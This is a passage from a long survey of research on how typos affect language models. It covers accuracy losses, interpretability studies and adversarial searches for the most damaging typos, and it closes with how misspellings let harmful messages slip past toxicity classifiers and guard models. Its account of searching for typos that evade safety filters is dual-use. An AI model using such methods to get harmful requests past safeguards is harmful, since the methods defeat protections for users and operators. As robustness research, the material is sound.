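| Some articles and prepositions dropped | 94.2% | −0.15 points |
| Fillers such as "um" added | 94.7% | −2.6 points |
| Question moved in front of the facts | 95.7% | −1.8 points |
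| Words replaced by others with the same sound | 99.0% | −0.33 points |

The compressed version fits the conclusion well, but the other four show that the relationship is loose. Dropping small words and adding fillers left almost the same share of tokens in place, yet the fillers did much more harm. They caused a loss of 2.6 points, close to the 3.07 points lost to adjacent-key typos, so the harm from adding tokens isn't always small.

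Having only 18 data points also makes these estimates imprecise. If the points were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the survival correlation would run from about 0.51 to 0.92. For new tokens it would run from about −0.66 to +0.21, so new tokens could still have a sizeable effect. The true uncertainty is larger because several of the 18 changes are successive edits of the same spoken version, with the fillers removed or the wording tightened.

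For a tester interested in typos, the larger problem is that only six of the 18 changes are typing errors, and only one of those is the adjacent-key typo. The rest mostly rewrite the question in a spoken style or alter its wording. A heavy rewrite destroys tokens, but it can also reorder the facts or change the question's meaning. When Qwen2.5 7B checked the compressed questions it had written, it marked 27% as no longer equivalent to the originals. Token survival may therefore partly measure how much the question changed overall. The correlation doesn't depend on the compressed version alone, since it rises to +0.82 without it, but it can't show that typos do harm by destroying tokens.

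A direct test of the tokens' effect has to change the tokens but not the letters. Kaplan and colleagues did this by asking Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, for the capitals of countries whose names are single tokens. It answered 95% of the questions correctly with the names whole and 88% with each name split into two tokens. The spelling stayed the same, so the seven-point drop came from the tokens alone. The split affected the one word that the answer depended on, so splitting a word elsewhere in a longer question would probably matter less.

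Broken tokens are unlikely to explain all the differences between typing errors. With the same share of characters changed, replacing letters reduced accuracy about ten times as much as swapping or doubling them. Hu and colleagues also attribute this gap to token survival, but a swap or a doubled letter breaks the token too. The toy tokenizer splits "nosie" into no, s, i, e and "noisse" into no, is, s, e, the same number of pieces as "noide". Swaps and doubled letters keep every letter of the original word, while a replacement removes one that the reader has to infer from the others.

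Hu and colleagues found further evidence for this when they let Qwen3 8B work through each problem before answering. The loss from adjacent-key typos shrank from 6.8 points to 1.8 and the loss from arbitrary wrong letters disappeared, but the loss from compressed questions grew from 27.0 points to 33.5. Thinking doesn't restore the original tokens, so a broken token can't by itself prevent a correct answer. A mistyped question still contains most of the information needed to work out the intended words, while a compressed one may have lost facts that thinking can't recover. The test covered one model and 164 mathematics problems, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

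### Recognising a word with and without its sentence

A reader can recover "noide" by looking for a word with similar spelling, or by guessing from context what fits in "The ___ from the street kept her awake". "Noise" and "node" have similar spellings, and "noise", "light", "music" and "smell" fit the sentence, so only "noise" meets both conditions. Kernighan and colleagues' 1990 spelling corrector also separated the two, using an error model for the letters and a prior for the word.

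Language models are good at guessing words from context, so a correct answer to a mistyped question doesn't show whether the model recognised the misspelled word. Moffett and Dhingra tested recognition separately with a task they call Adversarial Word Recovery. They gave a model an altered word with no sentence around it and asked for the original. Their collection has 7,911 words, altered by nine programs that imitate phonetic misspellings or typing errors, or substitute look-alike characters.

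The typos are the same mixture that the five people in the test saw, including some words with punctuation marks between the letters. Only one of the three programs that generated the typos uses a keyboard map, and only for words that Wikipedia's edit history doesn't cover, so adjacent-key typos are just part of what the scores measure.

| Reader | Typos restored without context |
|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 26.2% |
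| GNU Aspell, a spelling checker | 47.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 54.7% |
| People | 56.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.9% |
| GPT-4 | 66.2% |

Within each model family, larger versions restored more words. GPT-4 did better than the five people, and giving it 50 examples of altered words beforehand raised its score by less than a point. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these and would probably score higher. But no reader could score 100%, because some typos have several equally good solutions. "Nouse" is one adjacent-key slip away from "noise", "house" and "mouse", and a reader would need the surrounding sentence to tell which was meant.

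Short words were harder for every model. One wrong letter changes a third of the letters in a three-letter word but only a tenth of those in a ten-letter word, and short words resemble more other words in spelling. Across ten models and all kinds of alteration, the more accurate a model was, the shorter the words it missed (correlation −0.87). This suggests that larger models improve mainly on long words and still miss short ones, although Moffett and Dhingra write that they improve mainly on short words.

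To find out what context adds, Moffett and Dhingra altered one word in each of 5,000 abstracts of academic papers. They asked three open models to restore it, first alone and then with the whole abstract. These are the results for typos:

| | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored alone | 53% | 50% | 51% |
| Restored in the abstract | 74% | 63% | 63% |
| Words missed alone that context rescued | 51.8% | 42.0% | 34.5% |
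| Words restored alone that the model missed in context | 6.9% | 15.5% | 10.6% |

Context raised the scores by 11 to 21 points but also introduced errors. Each model missed some words within the abstract that it had restored when they appeared alone. A model might have chosen a more common phrase over the correct word, or handled the longer prompt badly.

The models were much more likely to restore a word in context if they had also restored it alone. Moffett and Dhingra conclude that context doesn't make up for weak word recognition. Part of the pattern must come from the words, though, because a badly damaged word is harder to restore with or without context. The results don't separate that effect from differences in the models' ability. The test is also stricter than most uses of a language model, where the exact word may not matter. Someone asking why "the noide from the street" keeps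 them awake will get useful advice even if the model reads "noide" as "traffic".

### Reassembling a split word

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (Llama 2 7B has 32). Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. A layer's two main parts are attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then updates each token's hidden state separately.

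These models process text from left to right, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The model first has all the pieces of a split word at the last fragment, so Kaplan and colleagues looked for the complete word in that fragment's hidden state.

They artificially split ordinary single-token words into fragments, for instance "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the hidden state of the last fragment with the input embedding of each token in the vocabulary, and counted a success if the closest match was the original word. In Llama 2 7B, the success rate began to climb after the first few layers and peaked at over 80% around layer 15. It then declined, perhaps because later layers prepare the prediction of the next word.

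With misspelled words, the curve had the same shape but a lower peak, at about 40%. The original word was the closest match in at least one layer for 66% of the misspellings, compared with 93.2% of the correctly spelled words that were split. The misspellings swapped, deleted or inserted letters but never replaced them. Since replacing letters lowers accuracy more than swapping them does, adjacent-key typos might have scored even lower.

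Neither percentage measures the share of typos that the model "understands". The 66% is lenient because it counts a word that is recovered at any layer, and the 40% may be too strict because a hidden state can contain useful information about a word without matching it more closely than any other. Both figures show that the intended word can often be read from the model's hidden states, but not that the model uses it to answer.

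Many words take several tokens even when spelled correctly. These words have no single token to serve as a comparison, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the hidden state of the word's last token into a new prompt and had the model repeat the word. At the best layers, the model repeated the full word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, the method failed at every layer, which suggests that the model has no unified representation of some rarer words. If one of those words contained a typo, the model would have less to match its tokens against.

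Removing the 100 tokens that normally came before each word lowered the success rates only slightly and didn't change their pattern. Context helped much more in the experiment with abstracts, but there the model had read the text on both sides of a word before being asked to restore it. In "The noide from the street kept her awake", the useful words come after the typo, so the model can use them only at later tokens, which this experiment didn't cover.

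### Testing what the parts do

To test whether the feed-forward networks help a model reassemble a split word, Kaplan and colleagues cancelled some of the networks' updates. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then identified the updates that resembled the whole word. These made up about 5% of the layers. Cancelling them reduced how often the whole word appeared in the hidden state from 85% to 18%, while cancelling the same number of random updates had almost no effect.

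This is causal evidence, but the test is partly circular. It used the same comparison to select the updates and to measure the result, so removing the updates that looked most like the word was likely to make the word harder to find. The experiment with capital cities is more convincing because it measured the model's answers. With split country names, Llama 2 7B got 88% right. Cancelling random updates lowered this to 74%, and cancelling those that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%. The feed-forward networks therefore seem to supply something the model needs in order to use the name.

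Both interventions used correctly spelled words, so their results may not carry over to typos, which have a wrong letter as well as unusual tokens. For typos, Kaplan and colleagues only observed the feed-forward updates. They found one that matched the intended word in about 70% of cases, often a few layers before the hidden state matched it, as one would expect if the feed-forward networks restore the word. But they did not remove the updates to see whether the model then misread the typo.

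The evidence on attention is also observational. In the second and third layers of Llama 2 7B, the last piece of a two-token word attended more to the first piece than a single-token word did to the word before it, but in most later layers it attended less. This is consistent with a model that combines the pieces early and then works mainly with the combined word, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't block that attention to test this.

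### Neurons that respond to typos

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for individual neurons and attention heads that deal with misspelling. They gave ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They then inserted a random letter or digit into the token that mattered most for the answer, for example turning "young" into "youneg". They tested each model only on definitions it had answered correctly without a typo.

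A typo changes both the letters and the number of tokens, and Tsuji and colleagues wanted to separate these effects. The tokenizer splits "youneg" into "you" and "neg", so they also tested the correctly spelled "young" split into "y" and "oung". They defined "typo neurons" as the 0.5% of units in the feed-forward networks whose activity rose most on typos compared with both the normal word and the split one.

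The Gemma 2 models had many of these neurons in the early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in the late ones. All had a good number in the middle layers. Tsuji and colleagues infer from other studies of those layers that early and late neurons use nearby letters and fragments, while middle ones use the wider sentence. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a neuron's position doesn't establish what it does.

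The researchers also switched off the typo neurons. If these neurons specialise in repairing typos, accuracy should fall on misspelled definitions and hardly change on correct ones. The table shows five of the ten models, all of which scored 100% on the correct definitions before the neurons were switched off because of how the researchers chose the questions.

| Model | One typo, nothing switched off | Correct text, typo neurons off | One typo, typo neurons off |
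|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 84% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 96% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 92% | 84% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96% | 93% | 85% |

Switching off the typo neurons did more damage in every model than switching off the same number of random neurons, but the typo neurons also matter for correct text. In six of the ten models, accuracy fell by more points on correct definitions than on misspelled ones. It fell equally in one, and the other three, all Qwen models, lost more on the misspelled definitions. Tsuji and colleagues accept that these neurons probably help with grammar or word structure in general. They also note that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disturbs, since both become more active.

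The first column of the table isn't comparable with the accuracy losses in other typo tests. The researchers used only questions the model had already answered correctly, so typos could lower accuracy but not raise it. They also put each error in the most important token, whereas a random typo would usually hit a less important one.

Tsuji and colleagues repeated the procedure with attention heads, the units within the attention part of a layer. The heads that reacted most strongly to typos mostly spread their attention over more of the text, so they could have been gathering context to identify the word, but switching them off didn't confirm this. In Gemma 2 27B, accuracy on misspelled definitions fell from 95% to 67% without these heads, and to 33% without the same number of random ones. All the Llama models scored below 20% whichever heads were removed. The researchers ran each experiment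 only once, and in the smallest Gemma model they selected only three heads, so one unlucky choice of random heads could change the comparison.

### Why typos are hard to trace

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, included adjacent-key typos among the changes they made to 300 Wikipedia passages. They compared how six small models (four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen 2.5) processed and continued the clean and altered texts. They scored the difference between two continuations from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). In the smallest GPT-2, adjacent-key typos in 5% of characters gave a score of 0.51, compared with 0.54 for arbitrary wrong characters. At 30%, the scores were 0.80 and 0.88.

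The gap again suggests that adjacent-key typos are slightly milder than arbitrary errors, but the arbitrary characters also included digits, capitals and punctuation, so the keyboard layout isn't the only difference. Replacing 5% of the tokens with random ones gave a much lower score of 0.18. Much of this difference arises because the typo rate is per character and the replacement rate is per token. A 5% typo rate damages about 23% of five-letter words, while token replacement changed only one token in twenty. The lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a typo is worse than a completely wrong word.

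Typos and arbitrary characters made GPT-2's hidden states less similar to those for clean text than any other change did. However, the measure compares the two texts position by position, and a typo can shift every word after it. If "noise" takes one token and "noide" takes four, every later word moves three positions to the right. The comparison then pairs unrelated words, which lowers the measured similarity even if the model processes both texts the same way. Chan and colleagues warn that their figures combine this mismatch with any real change in the model's processing.

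The same shift prevented a causal test of typos. In activation patching, researchers run a model on a damaged text but replace the output of one attention head with its output from the clean text. If the model's behaviour moves back towards normal, that head has contributed to the damage or to its repair. The method requires each position in the damaged text to have a match in the clean text, so Chan and colleagues used it only for replaced and shuffled tokens, which leave the length unchanged. In those tests, heads that tend to copy tokens into the output also tended to restore the model's predictions, with a correlation across heads of 0.74 for replaced tokens. The correlation doesn't show that copying caused the recovery, and it may not hold for misspelled words.

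For typos, they could only observe how attention changed. When 30% of characters were wrong, attention heads that normally continue repeated sequences tended to spread their attention more widely, but the correlation was weak (0.31). A typo that produces another real word would allow a stronger experiment. "Pill" and "pull" can each be a single token, so researchers could patch one head at a time and see which ones affect how the model interprets the sentence.

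## Searching for the typos that do most damage

A test with random typos estimates how much an ordinary slip lowers a model's performance, but two models with the same average can differ greatly in the worst case. Suppose a tester has 1,000 questions, each with 300 possible adjacent-key typos. One model fails on three of the 300 typos for every question. Another fails on ten of the questions whatever the typo, and never on the rest. With one random typo per question, both models fail on about 1% of the questions. If the tester can choose the typo, the first model fails on all 1,000 questions and the second still fails on only ten.

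Random typos are also fairly mild because many land on words that don't affect the answer. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* measured this with mathematics problems that contain an added, irrelevant sentence. Swapping letters in the relevant part lowered the accuracy of four open models by 21.0 points on average. The same amount of swapping in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. The relevant part includes the numbers, so some of the larger drop may come from swaps that changed them.

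### How the search works

A tester can try every one-typo version of a short message, but not every combination of typos. A 60-letter message has about 300 versions with one adjacent-key typo, about 44,000 with two and about a million billion with eight. Search programs therefore find the words that matter most, try typos in those words, keep the most harmful one and repeat.

Take the problem "Tom has 12 pears and gives 5 to Ann. How many are left?" and suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.92. The tester removes one word at a time and checks the probability again. If it is 0.90 without "pears", 0.70 without "gives" and 0.62 without "left", then "left" has the most influence (0.30), followed by "gives" (0.22). The tester then tries typos in those two words:

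| Typo | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| left → keft | 0.90 |
| left → lwft | 0.86 |
| gives → givrs | 0.88 |
| gives → gibes | 0.74 |

The search keeps "gibes", even though "left" ranked higher, because in this example the model can still read the misspellings of "left". The next round starts from "Tom has 12 pears and gibes 5 to Ann". Because the search never undoes a choice, it can miss two typos that do harm only together, so the true worst case may be worse than anything it finds.

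Many commercial models return only text, without these probabilities, but a tester can ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer, such as "B, 80%". Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, rank words by how far this stated confidence falls when they remove each one. They search for edits that lower the model's confidence, then check whether the answer changed too. This is an indirect way to look for wrong answers, since a model can be confident and wrong.

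A search that keeps trying typos until the answer changes can also blame a typo for a random change, because a model sometimes changes its answer even when the question stays the same. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of flipping a right answer, 20 attempts would produce at least one wrong answer 64% of the time, even if typos had no effect. The risk is probably greatest on questions that are difficult for the model. To confirm that a typo is harmful, the tester should run both the clean and the mistyped question several more times.

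### DeepWordBug

An early program of this kind was DeepWordBug, which Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, built to fool text classifiers. It needs the classifier's output scores but no knowledge of its inner workings. For a review such as "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", it can measure the influence of "favorite" in three ways:

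| Rule | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Replace-1 | Score of the whole sentence, minus its score with "favorite" replaced by an unknown word |
| Temporal head | Score of "This is definitely my favorite", minus the score of "This is definitely my" |
| Temporal tail | Score of "favorite restaurant", minus the score of "restaurant" |

A fourth rule adds the head and tail scores. The program then misspells the highest-ranked words by swapping two letters, deleting one, inserting one or replacing one. The new letters are random, so only some of the replacements are adjacent-key typos.

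DeepWordBug doesn't compare different misspellings of a word. One of the networks it targeted had a fixed dictionary and treated every word outside it as the same "unknown" word, so "favprite" and "favxrite" were identical to that network. A modern language model would split them into different tokens, so it makes sense to try several typos per word when searching against one.

Gao and colleagues tested the program on eight collections of text, mostly reviews and news items, allowing up to 30 edits per text. The table shows the average drop in accuracy from replacing letters, as a share of the original accuracy.

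| How the program chose words | Network that reads words | Network that reads characters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7% | 11% |
| By gradient | 16% | 22% |
| Replace-1 | 63% | 49% |
| Temporal head | 44% | 11% |
| Temporal tail | 68% | 32% |

The gradient estimates how the output would respond to a tiny change in each word's numerical representation. It did worse than most of the other rules even though it requires full access to the network. One likely reason is that the gradient may not predict the effect of a change as large as turning a word into "unknown".

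Thirty edits damage more than a third of the words in an Amazon review of average length (83 words). When the word-reading network had to label reviews positive or negative, editing randomly chosen words lowered its accuracy only from 95.5% to 93.9%, while choosing words by the temporal tail rule lowered it to 42.6%. Both methods made the same number of edits, so the gap comes from which words the program damaged. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton later used misspellings found by search to test a defence that restores words before classification.

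### The Adversarial Typo Attack

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, applied the same idea to language models that work through a problem step by step. Their Adversarial Typo Attack doesn't measure the probability of the correct answer. It looks for typos that make the model more likely to reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." If T is that sentence and Q is the mistyped question, the program tries to minimise

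L = −log p(T | Q)

Each round has four steps:

1. The program uses gradients to find the words with the most influence on L.
2. It repeatedly picks one of these words at random, then a random letter in it and a random error for that letter, to produce a batch of altered questions.
3. It calculates L for every question in the batch.
4. It keeps the question with the lowest L and starts the next round from there.

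This target works for any question, without the tester supplying an answer. The attack can succeed even if the model doesn't produce the sentence. If L falls from 12 to 10, for example, the probability of the sentence rises only from about 6 in a million to 45 in a million, but the same typo may also disturb the calculation. But the typo that most encourages a refusal may not be the one that most often causes a wrong answer, so a search aimed directly at the correct answer might do more harm.

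The program can replace a letter with one from an adjacent key, double a letter, omit a letter or add an extra space. It can change the question and any answer options, but not the worked examples or the instruction to think step by step. Gan and colleagues ran it on all the test problems in GSM8K and on 50 questions per topic from BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options. The table shows accuracy in percent by number of edits.

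| Test set | Model | Clean | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | 15.1 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 27.3 | 21.8 | 19.7 | 14.7 | 10.6 |
| | Mistral 7B | 43.7 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| | Gemma 7B | 39.9 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| BBH | Gemma 2B | 29.6 | 24.7 | 21.9 | 20.2 | 16.4 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 35.7 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 26.8 | 23.3 |
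| | Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 46.8 | 43.1 | 39.1 | 34.6 |
| | Gemma 7B | 42.4 | 40.6 | 38.1 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| MMLU | Gemma 2B | 34.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 27.5 | 22.6 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 35.1 | 31.6 | 30.2 | 28.9 | 27.5 |
| | Mistral 7B | 54.6 | 51.1 | 49.3 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| | Gemma 7B | 53.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 47.6 | 41.8 |

A single edit cost between 1.2 and 5.5 points on GSM8K, and eight edits cost Mistral 7B more than half of its correct answers. Gan and colleagues also compared four searched edits with random typos from the same list of errors. These are the averages over the three test sets:

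| Model | Clean | Random typos | Searched typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.1 | 47.5 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 45.3 | 45.0 | 37.0 |
| Vicuna 33B (typos found on Mistral 7B) | 49.8 | 49.2 | 40.1 |

Searched typos lowered scores four to thirty times as much as random ones. The upper figure means little because random typos lowered Gemma 7B's score by only 0.3 points, well within the noise. Gan and colleagues also give two clean MMLU scores for Mistral 7B, 54.6 and 56.6, so differences of a point or two in these tables are weak evidence. Such discrepancies can't explain the losses of 8 to 12 points from searched typos.

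These results are only weak evidence about adjacent-key typos, because the search chose extra spaces more often than any other error. Gan and colleagues describe these as extra spaces between words, but their examples also have spaces inside words. In a problem about the price of beef jerky, eight edits changed "beef" to "beec", "each" to "eacn" and "jerky" to "jer kg". A search limited to neighbouring keys would show how much of the harm comes from adjacent-key typos.

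Some edits may also have changed the question. One MMLU item asks what an objective should not be, and the right answer is "Broad". The search changed another option from "Time-bound" to "Tie-bound", which a reader might reasonably choose instead. The search could also alter numbers. Only 1.3% of the edited words were numerals, but at that rate about one question in ten would have an altered number after eight edits. The share is probably higher in GSM8K, where numbers are more common.

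### Whether the typos harm other models

The attack needs a model's weights to calculate gradients, so Gan and colleagues couldn't run it on ChatGPT or GPT-4. Instead, they tested those models, and three larger open ones, on the typos they had found by attacking Mistral 7B. This table shows GSM8K accuracy.

| Model | Clean | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 33.4 | 32.4 | 30.8 | 26.2 | 24.3 |
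| Vicuna 33B | 38.2 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 26.4 | 22.5 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 68.5 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 72 | 68 | 66 | 62 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 84 | 81 |

The typos harmed every other model less than they harmed Mistral 7B, which lost 24.5 points after eight edits. Random typos lowered Vicuna 33B's GSM8K score by only 0.8 points, while the transferred ones lowered it by 11.8, which is good evidence that the search accounted for the larger drop. The typos plausibly transfer because the important words depend mostly on the question, so damaging those words hurts any model answering it.

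GPT-4's small losses don't justify Gan and colleagues' conclusion that typos have a negligible effect on a model with human-level comprehension. The test used typos chosen to harm a much weaker model, and a search aimed at GPT-4 might have found worse ones. The GPT-4 and ChatGPT scores also come from samples of only 100 questions per test set. If eight edits broke ten of GPT-4's answers and fixed three, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 9% of the time.

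### Models from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Adversarial Typo Attack on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* ran a similar search in 2026, but on a fine-tuned model that picks from a fixed set of decisions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* cites both Gan and colleagues and DeepWordBug, but the errors it tests are random.

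*MSCR* (2025) tests OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Replacing words in math problems lowered its accuracy from 97.4% to 81.5% on GSM8K and from 98.2% to 91.4% on MATH500, a harder set. This suggests that even a strong reasoning model can be sensitive to small changes in wording. But replacing a word can change a problem's meaning more than misspelling it does, so these losses aren't an estimate of the effect of typos.

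*Brittlebench* defines the worst case differently, as the type of word-level change, such as typos or altered spacing, that lowered the average score most on each multiple-choice test. Across six tests, this loss averaged 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. But *Brittlebench* applied the same type of change to every question in a test, rather than searching for the most harmful typo for each question. Such a search could find much larger losses.

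### Ordinary typists and determined ones

Gan and colleagues present their attack as a realistic test because people make these kinds of error, but the program doesn't select the errors realistically. For each edit, it calculates a gradient and tries a batch of questions, whereas a typist slips without knowing which word the answer depends on. The random-typo scores are a better guide to ordinary use, although they are still synthetic.

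Gan and colleagues also call the edits imperceptible, partly because the edited questions still share most of their tokens with the originals. Token overlap measures how similar the questions are as computer input, and the team didn't test whether people notice the changes. An extra space is easy to miss, but most spelling checkers would underline "beec" and "eacn".

The usual reply is that rare failures still matter when a system has many users. If a typo causes a wrong answer to one mistyped question in 10,000, a service that receives ten million such questions a day will give 1,000 wrong answers because of typos. A search can't estimate how often harmful typos occur, because it selects for them. But a random test of 1,000 questions would miss a failure this rare about 90% of the time. Searching is a practical way to find examples of such failures, and a much larger random sample can then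 show how common they are.

The worst case matters directly when someone wants the model to fail. Suppose a person wants a sentiment classifier to label a hostile review positive, and 1% of random typos do this. If attempts are independent, the person has a 63% chance of success within 100 tries and 95% within 300. The person only needs to see the label after each try, not the model's gradients or probabilities. Limiting attempts or hiding the label makes the search harder, but the person could run it on an open model and submit only the result. People trying to get past a safety classifier can do the same.

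## Testing safety filters with mistyped text

Typos can make a safety filter miss a harmful message or block a harmless one. A test therefore needs both harmful and harmless messages, each in a clean and a mistyped version, and should count misses and false alarms separately.

In an invented example, a service receives 100,000 messages, of which 1% are harmful. With typos, its filter detects 84% of the harmful messages instead of 90%, and blocks 3% of the harmless ones instead of 2%.

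| | Clean | Mistyped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught (of 1,000) | 900 | 840 |
| Harmful messages missed | 100 | 160 |
| Harmless messages blocked (of 99,000) | 1,980 | 2,970 |
| Harmful share of all blocked messages | 31% | 22% |

With typos, the filter misses 60 more harmful messages and blocks 990 more harmless ones. The one-point rise in false alarms affects far more messages than the six-point fall in detection because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Which change matters more depends on how much harm a missed message can do. The example assumes every message contains typos. If only one in ten does, the increases shrink to 6 and 99.

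Many evaluations combine the two kinds of mistake in a single score called F1:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

A perfect filter has an F1 score of 1. In the example, F1 falls from 0.46 to 0.35. With the same error rates on a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, F1 would fall from 0.94 to 0.90. F1 scores are therefore comparable only between test sets with the same proportion of harmful messages, and readers can't tell from a lower score which kind of mistake became more common.

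### How typos affect each kind of filter

A word-list filter blocks any message that contains a listed word. If the list includes "hell", typing K instead of the first L produces "hekl", which the filter misses. Typing L instead of P turns "help" into "hell", so the filter blocks a harmless message. An operator could extend the filter to words one letter away from a listed word, but it would then block the correctly spelled words "help", "bell", "well" and "hello".

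A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples which words and phrases are associated with abuse. It scores each message, and the operator chooses the threshold above which to block. If one insult accounts for most of the score, a typo in that word can bring the score below the threshold, while a typo elsewhere may have no effect.

A guard model is a language model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, often according to a list of hazards. Meta's Llama Guard series is a well-known example. A guard model processes the whole message, so it can use the rest of the sentence to recover a mistyped word.

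The main model can also refuse a request itself. To refuse a mistyped one, it has to work out what the request means and then recognise that it should decline. A model might understand the request and still fail to decline it, for instance if nearly all the requests it learned to refuse in training were spelled correctly.

Some operators add a probe, a small classifier that uses the main model's internal activity instead of the text. The detector that David and colleagues tested is a probe. A probe benefits from the main model's ability to interpret the message, but a typo can change the activity that the probe relies on.

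Operators can place a filter before the main model, after it, or both. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for Singapore that works in both positions. A filter on the output is probably less exposed to typos, because a model usually replies in correct spelling even to a mistyped question.

### When the model understands what the filter misses

An input filter checks every message before the user gets a reply, so operators have a reason to choose a small, fast one. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) timed 15 guard models in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard took a median of 37 milliseconds per message, and the 8-billion-parameter version took 153.

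Moffett and Dhingra found that small models are often worse at recognising misspelled words. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews other tests of misspelled text and concludes that GPT-4 was the most resilient model tested. A small filter may therefore miss a misspelled word that the larger model behind it can still interpret.

The share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer is the product of three probabilities:

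P(filter misses the request) × P(model understands it) × P(model complies)

The second probability applies only to requests that the filter missed, and the third only to those that the model also understood. In another invented example, the filter misses 10% of harmful requests without typos, and the model understands all of those and complies with 5%, so 0.5% of the harmful requests succeed. If typos change these figures to 16%, 95% and 8%, the share rises to 1.2%. It more than doubles, although the filter's detection rate falls by only six percentage points.

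Heavily damaged text can get past a filter much more often than clean text and still produce fewer harmful answers, because the model often can't understand it. If the filter misses half of the requests, and the model understands a tenth of those and complies with 5% of the ones it understands, 0.25% of all requests succeed.

Multiplying averages from separate tests of the filter and the model can give the wrong answer, because messages that confuse the filter may also confuse the model.

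### Early tests on toxicity classifiers

Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores the toxicity of online comments, in February 2017. Later that month, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues altered nine phrases from its demonstration website (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). The original phrases scored between 79% and 91% for toxicity, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. Doubling one letter of an insult lowered one phrase's score from 84% to 20%.

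These results show that Perspective could fail badly on small changes, but not how often it would fail on ordinary typos. Hosseini and colleagues chose the changes by hand and described an attacker who keeps trying until the toxicity score falls. Most of the changes put dots or spaces between letters, and none was a keyboard-adjacent typo. The researchers also observed that Perspective was "somewhat robust" when they altered toxic words at random.

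The paper also reports false alarms, but these came from negation rather than typos. Insulting phrases still scored between 65% and 84% after "not" was added. Perspective gave most misspelled and random words a score of 34%, so a typo might have raised the score of a harmless comment, which would matter to an operator with a low threshold. Hosseini and colleagues did not test this.

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research. Automatically inserting typos, changing word boundaries and adding harmless words all weakened them. Classifiers that took characters as input were consistently more robust than those that took whole words, probably because a misspelled word keeps most of its characters but may be missing from a word-based classifier's vocabulary. Even without typos, the seven classifiers did well only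 on the type of data they were trained on.

Perspective has changed since these tests, so the 2017 scores don't show how later versions handled typos. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) describes it as greatly improved after early criticism, but *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found serious shortcomings after a 2022 update. Neither assessment is specifically about typos.

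### Guard models and mixed noise

Recent evaluations cover more filters and far more text, but most combine several kinds of damage. The Polish test by Krasnodębska and colleagues has 700 harmful and 200 safe texts, each with 1 to 20 random alterations. These included keyboard typos, missing accents, scanning errors and random changes to characters. The table gives F1 averaged over the "safe" and "unsafe" labels for some of the filters.

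| Filter | Clean | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on the Polish data | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.812 | 0.559 |

HerBERT, the compact Polish classifier, lost the least, but it had an advantage because Krasnodębska and colleagues trained it on texts from the same collection as the test set. GPT-4.1 lost the most. It is a general model, and they gave it only the names of the hazard categories.

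GPT-4.1's F1 score of 0.559 could result from very different errors. The model could have caught all 700 harmful texts but blocked about 174 of the 200 safe ones, which would make it unusable for ordinary customers. It could also have blocked no safe texts but missed about 391 harmful ones, which would make it unsafe. Krasnodębska and colleagues don't report misses and false alarms separately, so an operator can't tell from the score which problem to expect.

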